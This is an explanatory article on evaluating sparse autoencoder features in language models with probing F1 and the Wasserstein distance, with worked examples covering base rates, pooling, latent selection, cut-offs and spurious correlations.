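# Probing F1 and Wasserstein distance as measures of feature quality in language models

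## Features, probes and the question the two numbers answer

Researchers use probing F1 and the Wasserstein distance to judge the features an interpretability method finds inside a language model. Both scores require texts labeled as belonging to one of two classes, such as positive and negative product reviews. Probing F1 measures how well a small classifier can predict a text's class from a feature's values. The Wasserstein distance measures how far apart those values lie in the two classes. Papers that propose a new method often cite higher scores as evidence that its features are better. Judging that evidence requires some idea of what a feature is, where its values come from, and what "better" could mean.

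### From a text to a list of latent values

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each one through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers for the token, called its activation. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model that researchers still use as a test case, an activation has 768 numbers.

Many of those numbers vary with several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, define as a network representing more features than it has dimensions, so that the directions for different features overlap. The overlap causes interference, meaning that a reading along one feature's direction also picks up any overlapping features present on the same input. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated superposition in small networks, where adding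 a slight nonlinearity was enough to produce it.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train on a model's activations to pull the overlapping features apart. Its encoder turns an activation $x$ into a longer list of values $z$, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

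ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry of $z$ is a latent, and its value says how strongly that latent is active. Column $i$ of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$, the vector that the latent adds to the reconstruction, scaled by its value. In the basic version, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, take as their starting point, training minimises

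$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the sum of the latent values, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) dropped the penalty and kept only the $k$ largest latents for each token, a design called TopK. Both versions train on activations alone, without human labels. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) lists this as one of the method's advantages.

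For example, suppose a made-up SAE has three latents and its input activations have two numbers each, $x = (x_1, x_2)$. The encoder applies ReLU to $x_1 - 0.5$ for latent 1, $x_2 - 0.5$ for latent 2 and $-x_1 - x_2 - 0.5$ for latent 3.

| Token | Activation | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great | (2.5, 0.3) | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| kettle | (0.4, 1.9) | 0 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Awful | (−1.2, −0.8) | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

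If latent 1 has decoder direction (1, 0) and the decoder bias is zero, the decoder rebuilds "Great" as (2.0, 0), with a squared error of 0.5² + 0.3² = 0.34. Averaging the activations over tokens gives one list per text: (1.0, 0.7, 0) for the review "Great kettle" and (0, 0.7, 0.75) for "Awful kettle". This toy example gives "kettle" the same activation in both reviews, but in a real model it would depend on the word before it. Real SAEs differ from the toy mostly in size. The GPT-2 Small SAEs in *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) have 16,384 latents, of which 64 are active at a time.

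A person looking at the table would guess that latent 1 stands for "praise" and latent 2 for "kitchen goods". Praise is a concept, a property that people recognise in a text, while latent 1 is a unit that training produced, and nothing in the loss function makes the unit match the concept.

### Why a good reconstruction does not settle the matter

Most work on new SAE designs has compared reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity, because both quantities in the loss are easy to measure on any SAE. But an SAE could get the best possible score on both and still be only a lookup table, if it were so wide that it had a separate latent for every activation vector that ever occurs. Exactly one latent would be active on each token, and the reconstruction would be perfect. Gao and colleagues, who raise this case, call such an SAE "completely structure-less and uninteresting", and Karvonen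 and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction is "necessary but not sufficient" for evaluation.

No real SAE is that wide, but the problem persists at ordinary sizes. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs of seven designs, including the Matryoshka SAE, which learns nested dictionaries from coarse to fine. It reconstructed activations slightly worse than the best of the other designs but came out ahead on five of the eight measures. Reconstruction therefore cannot serve as a proxy for all the other measures, though the result does not prove that Matryoshka features are better, since those measures may have faults too.

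Nobody knows what a model's true features are, as Chanin (2026) points out in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, so researchers can't compare the latents with them directly. They use labelled concepts instead. They take a property that people have already annotated in thousands of texts, such as the language of a document, the profession in a biography or the sentiment of a review, and check whether some latent tracks it, even though the SAE never saw the labels.

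The substitute test assumes that a good SAE should have a latent for this particular concept. Gao and colleagues list this as a major limitation of their own version, since it "leans on strong assumptions about what kinds of features are natural". A failed search is hard to interpret for the same reason. The layer may not represent the concept in that form, the SAE's design may rule out the right latent, the training data may contain too few examples, or the encoder may be poor at finding a latent that exists. Labelled concepts also cover only a small part of what a language model represents, so the test leaves most latents in any SAE unexamined.

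### Four meanings of feature quality

Suppose a latent does seem to track positive sentiment. "This is a good sentiment feature" could then mean at least four different things.

The weakest meaning is that the concept can be read from the feature, so knowing the latent's value helps one guess whether a review is positive. A second is that the feature is selective, responding only to positive sentiment. A third is that it is complete, responding whenever positive sentiment is present. The fourth is that it is causal, so changing the latent's value changes what the model writes or predicts.

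A feature can have one of these properties and lack the others. A latent for enthusiasm of any kind would separate good reviews from bad ones very well but also respond to football reports, so it would be readable but not selective. A latent that responds only to the word "love" in reviews might be almost perfectly selective but miss most positive reviews. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) looked for neurons that respond "if (and ideally only if)" a concept is present, and treated the "if" and the "only if" as separate evidence. Many false alarms with few misses suggest that a neuron represents something broader than the label, or several unrelated things. Few false alarms with many misses suggest something narrower, such as French nouns when the label is French text.

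The causal property can be weak even when the others look strong. Gurnee and colleagues found single neurons that were active almost only in French text, then forced them to zero and measured how much worse the model became at predicting French. Switching off one neuron raised the loss on French sequences by 8% on average in a model with 70 million parameters, but by 0.2% in a model with 6.9 billion. Someone who knew only how well such a neuron identifies French could not have predicted that difference.

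Published definitions do not always specify which property they refer to. Chanin defines SAE quality as the degree to which latent directions align with semantically meaningful features, which loosely fits the first three meanings but leaves out the fourth. In their survey of 138 studies, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) also split the causal meaning. A feature may predict sentiment, it may steer the model's output towards a sentiment, or it may be part of how the model itself judges sentiment, and they call for different tests in each case. Shi and colleagues arrange such claims on a scale and put a successful probe near the lower end, because claims near the upper end require an intervention on the feature.

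### One latent, ten reviews

Here are the values of one invented latent, averaged over the tokens of each text, on ten product reviews.

| Reviews | Latent values |
|---|---|
| Positive | 0, 0.8, 1.1, 1.4, 1.7 |
| Negative | 0, 0, 0, 0.3, 0.9 |

Each row is a small sample from a class-conditional distribution, which is the distribution of the latent's values over texts of one class. The positive values are mostly higher, but the rows overlap, since one positive review has the value 0 and one negative review reaches 0.9.

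A probe is a simple classifier that predicts the label from these values. With a single latent, it amounts to a cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.5, the probe marks five reviews as positive. Four of these are correct and one is a false alarm. The probe also misses the positive review whose value is 0. F1 combines the false alarms and misses into one number between 0 and 1, here 0.8. It measures how well this latent alone detects positive reviews.

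The Wasserstein distance (W1) needs no cut-off. If you picture each row as a pile of sand along a number line, W1 is the least average distance you have to move the sand to turn one pile into the other. It measures how far the latent's values shift between negative and positive reviews, and for these two rows it is 0.76 in the latent's own units.

Changing a single value can change W1 without changing F1. If the highest score among the positive reviews were 17 instead of 1.7, the probe would still make the same predictions with the cut-off at 0.5, so F1 would stay at 0.8, but W1 would rise to 3.82.

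Both numbers are mainly evidence of quality in the first sense, that the concept can be read from the feature. F1 also has some bearing on selectivity and completeness, because it counts false alarms and misses, but only among the texts in the dataset. The ten reviews include no football reports, for example, so a latent for general enthusiasm would not score lower for also firing on them. Neither number tests quality in the causal sense, because both are computed without changing the model. A latent with no effect on the output could therefore score well on both.

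### From thermometers to benchmarks

Probing is older than SAEs and began with image classifiers. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained a separate linear classifier on each layer of a network and compared these probes to thermometers, which take a reading without influencing the network. In ResNet-50, a standard image model, the probe's error fell almost steadily with depth, from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 after the last block. Later layers compute everything from earlier ones, so they cannot contain more information about the image, but they put it in a form that a linear classifier can use more easily. A probe score therefore measures how accessible a concept is to a simple classifier, and a low score does not show that the information is absent.

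Gurnee and colleagues probed small sets of neurons instead of whole layers. Their k-sparse probes use at most k neurons, so a probe with k = 1 tests a single neuron. They ran these probes for more than 100 concepts in seven language models and chose F1 as the main score because they considered the positive class more important than the negative. They also plotted the distributions of a neuron's activations inside and outside a target context, such as French text versus all other text. W1 measures the distance between two such distributions.

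Gao and colleagues extended probing to SAEs. They assembled 61 yes-or-no classification datasets, fitted a one-variable logistic probe to every latent, and reported the lowest loss for each dataset, not F1. They kept this "probe loss" separate from their other measures, which covered whether a short explanation captures when a latent is active and how widely removing the latent disturbs the model's predictions.

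Most comparisons now use SAEBench, an evaluation suite that Chanin calls the "de-facto standard". Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) released a beta version in December 2024, and version 1.0 followed in March 2025 with more than 200 SAEs trained for comparison. The suite has eight measures in four groups: concept detection, which includes sparse probing; interpretability, judged by a language model; reconstruction; and disentanglement, meaning whether separate concepts occupy separate latents. The probing part originally covered 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, including Amazon review sentiment, and reported accuracy. A later variant, sae-probes, uses 113 datasets. Unlike probing, some of the other measures intervene on the model. RAVEL, for example, swaps latent values to make the model place Paris in Japan, then checks whether it still gives French as the language spoken in Paris.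 A probing result alone covers only part of what the suite measures, and Karvonen and colleagues advise against merging the eight measures into a single score.

The pairing of F1 with W1 comes from Koromilas and colleagues, who propose PolySAE, an SAE whose decoder also multiplies latents together. They report both scores on SAEBench's probing datasets, using one latent per task. They include W1 because a probe fits its decision boundary after the fact, so the boundary may not reflect how the latent's values are distributed, whereas W1 compares the two whole distributions. They report gains on both scores and interpret the larger distances as a sign that the F1 gains don't come only from a well-placed boundary. This interpretation is most convincing when the two scores move together. On Amazon sentiment, with TopK SAEs trained on Google's Gemma-2-2B, the PolySAE version has the larger W1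 but the lower F1.

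## From labelled texts to a probing F1 score

To get a probing F1 score, researchers collect labelled texts, reduce each text to one number per latent, choose a few latents, fit a classifier to them and test it on new texts. Choices at every step can change the score even if the SAE stays the same. SAEBench's settings are the natural reference point for these choices.

### The texts and the questions

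The five datasets in SAEBench's probing measure cover professions in short biographies, the category and sentiment of Amazon reviews, the language of a document, the programming language of GitHub files and the topic of news articles. Most have more than two classes, so Karvonen and colleagues turned each class into a separate one-against-the-rest task. A set of five professions, for example, gives five tasks of the form "nurse or not nurse". Each task has 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts, all cut off after 128 tokens.

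One-against-the-rest questions tend to have few positive examples. Karvonen and colleagues use at most five classes at a time, which keeps the share of positives (the base rate, π) at 0.2 or above. Chanin found a mean accuracy of 0.722 for single-latent probes on an SAE from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models. If π were 0.2 in every task, a classifier that always answered "no" would be right 80% of the time, more often than those probes. The tasks are therefore probably much more evenly balanced than the minimum of 0.2 suggests.

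The sae-probes variant comes from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025). They deliberately included some hard datasets among the 113. In some tasks, the probe must predict whether a headline ran on the front page, or whether one sentence logically follows from another. For each task, they train on up to 1,024 texts and test on at least 100 (1,945 on average).

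### From token values to one number per text

A 100-token review yields 100 values for each latent, but the probe takes only one value per latent. Researchers usually combine the values by taking their mean or maximum, which is called pooling. Some skip pooling and use only the last token's value.

Suppose latent A has the value 12 on the word "refund" and 0 on the other 99 tokens, while latent B has the value 0.5 on every token.

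| Value for the whole review | Latent A | Latent B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.12 | 0.5 |
| Maximum | 12 | 0.5 |
| Last token | 0 | 0.5 |

Taking the mean favours latents that are weakly active throughout a text over those that are strongly active somewhere in it, and taking the maximum does the reverse. If a reviewer mentions the concept only once, averaging can make the evidence hard to distinguish from background activity. The maximum keeps that evidence, but it also keeps mistaken activations. A latent that fires by mistake on 1% of tokens will fire at least once in 72% of texts with 128 tokens, assuming the mistakes are independent, though its mean activation in such a text would stay close to zero.

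Text length also affects the score under both kinds of pooling. If latent A fires exactly once in every review, its mean is 0.6 in a review of 20 tokens and 0.12 in a review of 100. With the maximum, the latent that fires by mistake does so in 18% of texts with 20 tokens and 72% of the longer ones. If unhappy customers write longer reviews, either latent may appear to track sentiment.

Karvonen and colleagues tried both the mean and the maximum over tokens and kept the mean because its accuracy was slightly higher. They leave out padding and the markers for the start and end of a text because some SAEs are trained without them. Kantamneni and colleagues read only the last token, as most earlier probing studies did. The model has processed the whole text by then, but it may no longer represent the concept there. When they switched to the maximum over all tokens on 60 of their datasets, SAE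 probes beat an ordinary probe on the model's last-token activation in 19.6% of them, up from 2.2%. That share fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probe could also use all the tokens, so some of the gain came from the unequal comparison.

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, also found that pooling and the binarization threshold significantly affected their results. Binarization replaces each latent's value with 1 if the latent is active enough and 0 if it isn't. An F1 score is hard to compare with others if its pooling method isn't reported.

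### Choosing the latents

Each text now has one number per latent, which can mean 16,384 numbers or more, and the probe may use only $k$ of them. Both variants choose by mean difference. For latent $i$, this is its average value on positive training texts minus its average on negative ones:

$$d_i = \bar z_i^{\,+} - \bar z_i^{\,-}$$

Kantamneni and colleagues rank latents by the absolute value of $d_i$, so a latent that is active mainly on negative texts can also rank first. In their task of deciding whether a historical figure is male, a top latent separates the classes well by responding to references to women. A high score with $k = 1$ can therefore belong to a latent for the opposite concept, and the sign of the probe's weight shows whether the latent matches the concept or its opposite.

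Mean difference is quick to compute, and Karvonen and colleagues chose it because Gurnee and colleagues had found that it did about as well as more elaborate methods. But it depends on the size of a latent's values as well as on how reliably the latent responds, so it can favour a latent that is worse at detecting the concept. Suppose one latent has the value 10 on 30% of the positive texts and 0 everywhere else, giving a mean difference of 3. Another has the value 1 on 95% of the positive texts and on 5% of the negative ones, and 0 otherwise, giving 0.9. With $k = 1$, the procedure picks the first latent, which has an F1 of 0.46 on balanced data, while the second would have scored 0.95. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting a probe to every latent, which takes much more computation.

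### How good the best useless latent looks

Anyone who searches through thousands of latents will find one that looks promising, even if none of them is related to the concept. We can measure how promising a latent looks by its AUROC, which is the probability that the latent has a higher value on a random positive text than on a random negative one, with ties counted as half. A latent that carries no information about the label should have an AUROC of 0.5.

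In a finite sample the AUROC of such a latent scatters around 0.5. If its values have no ties, the standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{n_1 + n_0 + 1}{12\, n_1 n_0}}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of positive and negative texts. With 500 texts in each class, σ is 0.018. The scatter is close to a normal distribution, and the largest of 16,384 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 4 standard deviations above its mean. The luckiest of 16,384 useless latents should therefore reach an AUROC of about 0.5 + 4 × 0.018, or 0.57, on the texts used to select it.

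The highest F1 that a latent reaches by chance depends much more on the number of texts than on the number of latents. With 50 texts per class it is 0.73, which a researcher could easily mistake for evidence of a weak sentiment feature. With 2,000 per class it falls to 0.54. Increasing the number of latents from 16,384 to 65,536, with 500 texts per class, raises it only from 0.57 to 0.58. Real latents are correlated, so the highest chance score is slightly lower than the calculation implies.

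Held-out data removes this excess. The latent scored well on the training texts by chance, so on new texts the same latent has an expected AUROC of 0.5 again. This only works if the test texts play no part in any choice. Trying several layers, SAEs or values of $k$ and reporting the best test score is another search, which inflates the score in the same way. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge a slight leak of this kind, because they looked at test scores when deciding which SAEs and which $k$ to use in their main experiments. They argue that it matters little, since they relied on trends across many datasets.

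When there are few training texts, a useless latent can outrank the right one by chance. Testing the selected latent on held-out texts doesn't correct this mistake, so the score will understate the SAE's quality. A low score from a small dataset is therefore weak evidence that the SAE lacks the right latent.

### Fitting the probe

The standard probe is logistic regression. With a single latent whose value on a text is $z$, it estimates the probability that the text is positive as

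$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(wz + b)}}$$

Training adjusts the weight $w$ and the offset $b$ so that the probabilities fit the labels. By default the probe answers "positive" when $p$ is above 0.5. For a positive $w$ this happens when $z$ is above $-b/w$, so the training data determine where the cut-off falls. Chanin points out that a latent can therefore be active far more often than it should without lowering its F1 score, because the probe can set the cut-off above the unwanted activity.

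With more latents, each gets its own weight. The sae-probes variant adds an L1 penalty, a term proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes the weights of unhelpful latents to zero. Kantamneni and colleagues try ten strengths for this penalty and keep the one that works best on validation texts held out from the training data. For datasets of more than 128 texts, they hold out a fifth of the texts. For most smaller datasets, they use cross-validation, splitting the data into six parts and using each part once as the validation set. According to Chanin, this tuning makes the results less sensitive to the details of probe training.

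| Setting | SAEBench's original probing | sae-probes |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 35, from 5 datasets | 113 |
| Training texts per task | 4,000 | Up to 1,024 |
| Length limit | 128 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Value per text | Mean over tokens | Last token |
| Probe | Logistic regression | Logistic regression with a tuned L1 penalty |
| Latents (k) | 1, 2 and 5 | Mainly 16 and 128 |
| Score | Accuracy | AUROC, with F1 and accuracy added in SAEBench's version |

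The suite's software package, *SAE Bench*, offers the two variants as separate evaluations, so "we ran SAEBench's sparse probing" could refer to either. The choice matters because the two can give substantially different accuracies on the same SAE. On one Gemma Scope SAE, Chanin measured 0.722 with the original version and 0.763 with sae-probes at $k = 1$. At $k = 5$, the original version scored higher, at 0.852 compared with 0.800 for sae-probes.

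### What the number of latents tests

With $k = 1$, the score describes one latent. If the score is high, a person could use that latent as a detector, which is why Karvonen and colleagues focus on this setting.

With $k = 5$ the probe can combine latents. One latent might respond to praise for a product and another to thanks for fast delivery, and together they would catch positive reviews that either one alone would miss. Weights can also be negative, so the probe could add a latent for enthusiasm and subtract one for sarcasm. A good score then shows that a few latents together capture the concept, though perhaps no single latent represents it. The jump from 0.722 to 0.852 in Chanin's measurements suggests that this is common in SAEBench's tasks. Elsewhere in their suite, Karvonen and colleagues treat a concept as split over several latents if adding one more raises F1 by over 0.03.

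At $k = 16$, the score mostly reflects how much information about the concept the SAE has kept in an accessible form, because sixteen weighted latents can express quite a complicated rule. Kantamneni and colleagues chose 16 as a compromise that is still easy to interpret and less likely to overfit, and 128 when they wanted the best performance. The example run in *SAE Probes Benchmark*, the software package for their tasks, uses $k = 1$ and $k = 16$. A claim that individual latents match human concepts needs the score at $k = 1$, even when the score at $k = 16$ is strong.

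Sparsity also affects the comparison. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAEs with more active latents per token made better probes, while the total number of latents hardly mattered. Karvonen and colleagues got their best results for $k = 1$ from the oldest SAE design, with over 200 active latents per token, which is more than researchers normally allow. A new method may score higher only because it activates more latents, so Karvonen and colleagues recommend comparing methods across a range of sparsities.

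### How F1 follows from two error rates

Two rates describe how well the probe labelled the test texts. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of positive texts that the probe marks as positive. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of negative texts that it marks as positive. In the ten-review example, the TPR was 0.8 and the FPR was 0.2.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of marked texts that really are positive, and recall, which is another name for TPR. In terms of true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN), it is

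$$F_1 = \frac{2TP}{2TP + FP + FN}$$

To see the role of the base rate, take $N$ test texts, of which $\pi N$ are positive. The counts are then

$$TP = \pi N \cdot TPR, \qquad FP = (1-\pi)N \cdot FPR, \qquad FN = \pi N (1 - TPR)$$

Substituting these and cancelling $N$ gives

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi\,TPR}{\pi\,TPR + (1-\pi)\,FPR + \pi}$$

TPR and FPR are each calculated within a single class, so they don't depend on how many texts of each class the dataset contains, but F1 does because its formula includes π. A probe with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.1 has an F1 of 0.8 / 0.95, or 0.84, on balanced data. If only 5% of the texts are positive, its F1 is 0.08 / 0.185, or 0.43.

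When 50 of 1,000 texts are positive, the probe finds 40 of them. It also marks 95 of the 950 negative texts (10%) as positive. About 70% of the texts it marks as positive are therefore negative, although the latent and the cut-off are the same as before. So F1 scores from datasets with different base rates can't be compared directly. Kantamneni and colleagues' class-imbalance experiments, in which π runs from 0.05 to 0.95, would produce very different F1 scores even for a latent that behaved the same way throughout.

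### The score for always answering "positive"

A probe that ignores the text and always answers "positive" has a TPR and an FPR of 1. The formula then reduces to

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1 + \pi}$$

Always predicting "positive" gives an F1 of 0.667 on balanced data. A coin flip gives 0.5, because an uninformed guesser's F1 rises the more often it guesses "positive". An F1 of 0.70 on a balanced task is therefore barely better than what is possible with no information. The always-positive score falls to 0.333 at π = 0.2 and 0.095 at π = 0.05, so an average F1 of 0.6 over many tasks is impossible to judge without their base rates. It would be below the always-positive score if all the tasks were balanced, and nearly double it if they all had π = 0.2.

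Some papers report macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores computed with each class in turn as the positive one. A probe that always answers "positive" gets an F1 of 0 for the negative class, because it never identifies a negative text. On balanced data its macro F1 is therefore (0.667 + 0) / 2, or 0.333, while a coin flip scores 0.5. Gallifant and colleagues report a macro F1 above 0.8 for classifiers on SAE features. An ordinary F1 above 0.8 would be less impressive, since the uninformed baseline is higher. When a paper writes only "F1", readers have to guess which version it means.

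### The cut-off

F1 also changes with the cut-off. On the ten reviews, a cut-off of 0.5 gives an F1 of 0.80. Lowering it to 0.2 adds a false alarm, and F1 falls to 0.73. Raising it to 1.0 removes all false alarms but misses two positive reviews, and F1 is 0.75.

The probability cut-off that gives the highest F1 is half of the best F1 the probe can reach, which is below 0.5 for any imperfect probe. The denominator of F1, $2TP + FP + FN$, equals the number of texts the probe marks as positive plus the number that are positive. Marking one more text, which has probability $p$ of being positive, adds on average $2p$ to the numerator and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 only if $2p$ is larger than the current F1.

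For rare concepts, this makes logistic regression's default cut-off of 0.5 a poor choice. Suppose a binary latent is on for 80% of positive texts and 10% of negative ones. With π = 0.05, a text on which it is active has a 30% chance of being positive, so a well-fitted probe with the default cut-off labels no text positive, and its F1 is 0. With a cut-off of 0.25, its F1 is 0.43. A reader who saw only the F1 of 0 would conclude that the SAE had no feature for the concept. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the cut-off on validation texts or by giving the rare class more weight in training. Choosing the cut-off on the test texts would reintroduce selection by luck.

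### F1 and its alternatives

Accuracy is the share of all texts that the probe labels correctly. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on positive texts and the accuracy on negative ones, or $(TPR + 1 - FPR)/2$. The table compares all five scores for a probe that answers "positive" whenever the on-off latent is on and for one that always answers "positive".

| Score | Latent, π = 0.5 | Latent, π = 0.05 | Always "positive", π = 0.5 | Always "positive", π = 0.05 |
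|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| Macro F1 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| AUROC | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

On balanced data, accuracy is easy to interpret and has an obvious baseline of 0.5, so there is little reason to prefer F1. Accuracy becomes misleading when positives are rare. At π = 0.05, the latent's accuracy of 0.90 is worse than the 0.95 that a probe would get by always predicting "negative".

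Balanced accuracy is suited to averaging over tasks with different base rates, because uninformed guessing always scores 0.5. Like F1, it depends on the cut-off.

Kantamneni and colleagues chose AUROC because it needs no cut-off. With $k = 1$, it also doesn't depend on the probe once the latent and the sign of its weight are fixed, because logistic regression on one latent can only keep the order of the texts or reverse it. AUROC is therefore the better choice for measuring how well a latent separates two classes, but it can overstate how well the latent would work as a detector. At π = 0.05, the latent in the table has an AUROC of 0.85, yet 70% of the texts it flags are false positives.

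F1 is most useful when the positive class is rare, the goal is to find it, and false alarms cause problems. It should then be calculated on test data with the same base rate that the detector will meet in practice. AUROC or accuracy would work at least as well for comparing two SAEs on balanced benchmark tasks. If a paper reports TPR, FPR and π alongside F1, readers can work out everything in the table except AUROC.

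### When the label brings something else with it

All of these scores measure agreement with the labels, but a latent can agree with the labels because it detects something correlated with the labelled property. Suppose that in a balanced set of reviews, 80% of the positive reviews and 20% of the negative ones are about books. A latent that detects books perfectly, regardless of sentiment, would have a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2. Its F1 for sentiment would be 0.8, the same as that of the latent in the ten reviews. Held-out texts from the same dataset wouldn't expose the problem, because they contain the same imbalance.

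One check holds the suspected factor fixed by testing on book reviews alone. The latent is active on every book review, so its AUROC drops to 0.5. But its F1 rises to 0.89, because 80% of the book reviews are positive and an always-active latent is equivalent to always answering "positive". This check therefore needs either AUROC or a rebalanced subset.

Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE latent that distinguished texts by people from texts by ChatGPT with an AUROC of 0.82, yet fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. In their dataset, the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts more often in a space. Their probes read only the last token of each text, so this formatting difference was enough to tell the two apart. A logistic regression on the model's raw activations also responded most strongly to punctuation, so the problem lay in the dataset and not in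 the SAE.

Other cases are harder to settle. One latent picked out headlines from Barack Obama's presidency with an AUROC of 0.78, although its automatically generated description was about strings of numbers and mathematical notation. Kantamneni and colleagues consider this latent spurious. But the description may be wrong, since they also found a latent that identified places in Italy almost perfectly but was described as being about researchers' names.

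Similarly, a probe can score well by detecting vocabulary rather than a concept. In a task about whether an English sentence contains the phrase "living room", one latent reached an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations its AUROC fell to 0.64, and it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. The latent was detecting the English words, which can't be distinguished from detecting the idea of a living room when the dataset is only in English.

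Researchers can remove some of these shortcuts in advance. Karvonen and colleagues drop the first 150 characters of every GitHub file so that the probe can't identify the programming language from a licence notice, though they call this a crude fix. Matching the two classes for length and topic would remove other obvious shortcuts, but not those the researchers haven't thought of.

Labels can also be wrong. CoLA, a widely used dataset of sentences marked as grammatical or ungrammatical, contains many doubtful labels, which Kantamneni and colleagues noticed through a latent that fires on ungrammatical text. The latent's AUROC was only 0.76, but many of the sentences on which it disagreed with the label did look ungrammatical. They asked three language models to judge 1,000 CoLA sentences, and the majority vote differed from the label for 25% of them. The true error rate may be lower, since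 an earlier check with native speakers found 13% disagreement. Where the vote and the label differed, the single latent agreed with the vote more often than a probe with 128 latents did, and the ordinary probe on the model's activations agreed least often. If a quarter of the labels really were wrong, a latent that recognised grammatical sentences perfectly would have an accuracy of 0.75, and a probe that had learned the annotators' mistakes would score higher.

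## Computing the Wasserstein distance between the two classes

W1 compares all of a latent's pooled values on positive texts with all of those on negative texts. The result is in the latent's own units, which cause most of the problems with W1.

### Moving one class onto the other

To turn the sand picture from the first section into a formula, give both piles the same total weight. A transport plan lists how much sand to move from each positive value to each negative value. Moving sand costs its weight times the distance, and W1 is the cost of the cheapest plan:

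$$W_1 = \min_{\gamma}\ \sum_{i,j} \gamma_{ij}\,\lvert z_i^{+} - z_j^{-}\rvert$$

Here $\gamma_{ij}$ is the amount of mass moved from positive text $i$ to negative text $j$. With $n_1$ positive and $n_0$ negative texts, each positive text starts with mass $1/n_1$ and each negative text must end up with $1/n_0$. Each class has a total mass of 1 however many texts it contains, so W1 doesn't depend on the base rate, which is an advantage over F1.

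Finding the plan with the smallest total distance is slow in general but faster on a number line. Ramdas, García Trillos and Cuturi (2015), in *On Wasserstein Two Sample Testing and Related Families of Nonparametric Tests*, prove that on a line this plan keeps the sand in order. Suppose a plan moves sand from 0 to 0.9 and the same amount from 0.8 to 0, a total distance of 1.7. Swapping the destinations cuts the total to 0.1. A swap of this kind never increases the total distance, so the smallest value in the positive class can always go to the smallest value in the negative class, the next smallest to the next, and so on.

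For samples of equal size, the whole calculation is to sort both classes, pair them off in order and average the distances. For the ten reviews from the first section:

| Order | Positive | Negative | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The distances add up to 3.8, so W1 is 3.8 / 5 = 0.76.

If one class has more texts, some of the sand has to be split. With positive values 1 and 3 and negative values 0, 0, 1 and 2, each positive text has twice as much sand as a negative one, so its value appears in two pairs. The pairs are 1–0, 1–0, 3–1 and 3–2, and W1 is their average difference, 5 / 4 = 1.25. The `wasserstein_distance` function in SciPy, a standard Python library, works whether or not the classes are the same size.

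### The area between two curves

A second formula gives the same number and makes it easier to compare W1 with a probe's error rates. Let $G_+(t)$ be the share of positive texts on which the latent's value is at most $t$, and $G_-(t)$ the same share for negative texts. Then

$$W_1 = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \lvert G_+(t) - G_-(t)\rvert \, dt$$

To see why, take any point $t$ on the number line. If 20% of the positive sand and 60% of the negative sand lie to its left, then 40% of the sand has to cross that point. Adding up the crossings at every point gives the total distance moved.

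A probe that marks a text as positive when the latent is above $t$ has a TPR of $1 - G_+(t)$ and an FPR of $1 - G_-(t)$. The gap between the two curves at $t$ is therefore $\lvert TPR - FPR\rvert$.

| Cut-off between | TPR | FPR | Gap | Gap × width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| 0.3 and 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 and 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 and 1.1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.12 |
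| 1.1 and 1.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| 1.4 and 1.7 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.06 |

The last column again adds up to 0.76, which is W1, the area under the gap. The best balanced accuracy that a single cut-off can reach depends only on the greatest gap, which statisticians call the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. Here the greatest gap is 0.6, so the best balanced accuracy is (1 + 0.6) / 2, or 0.8.

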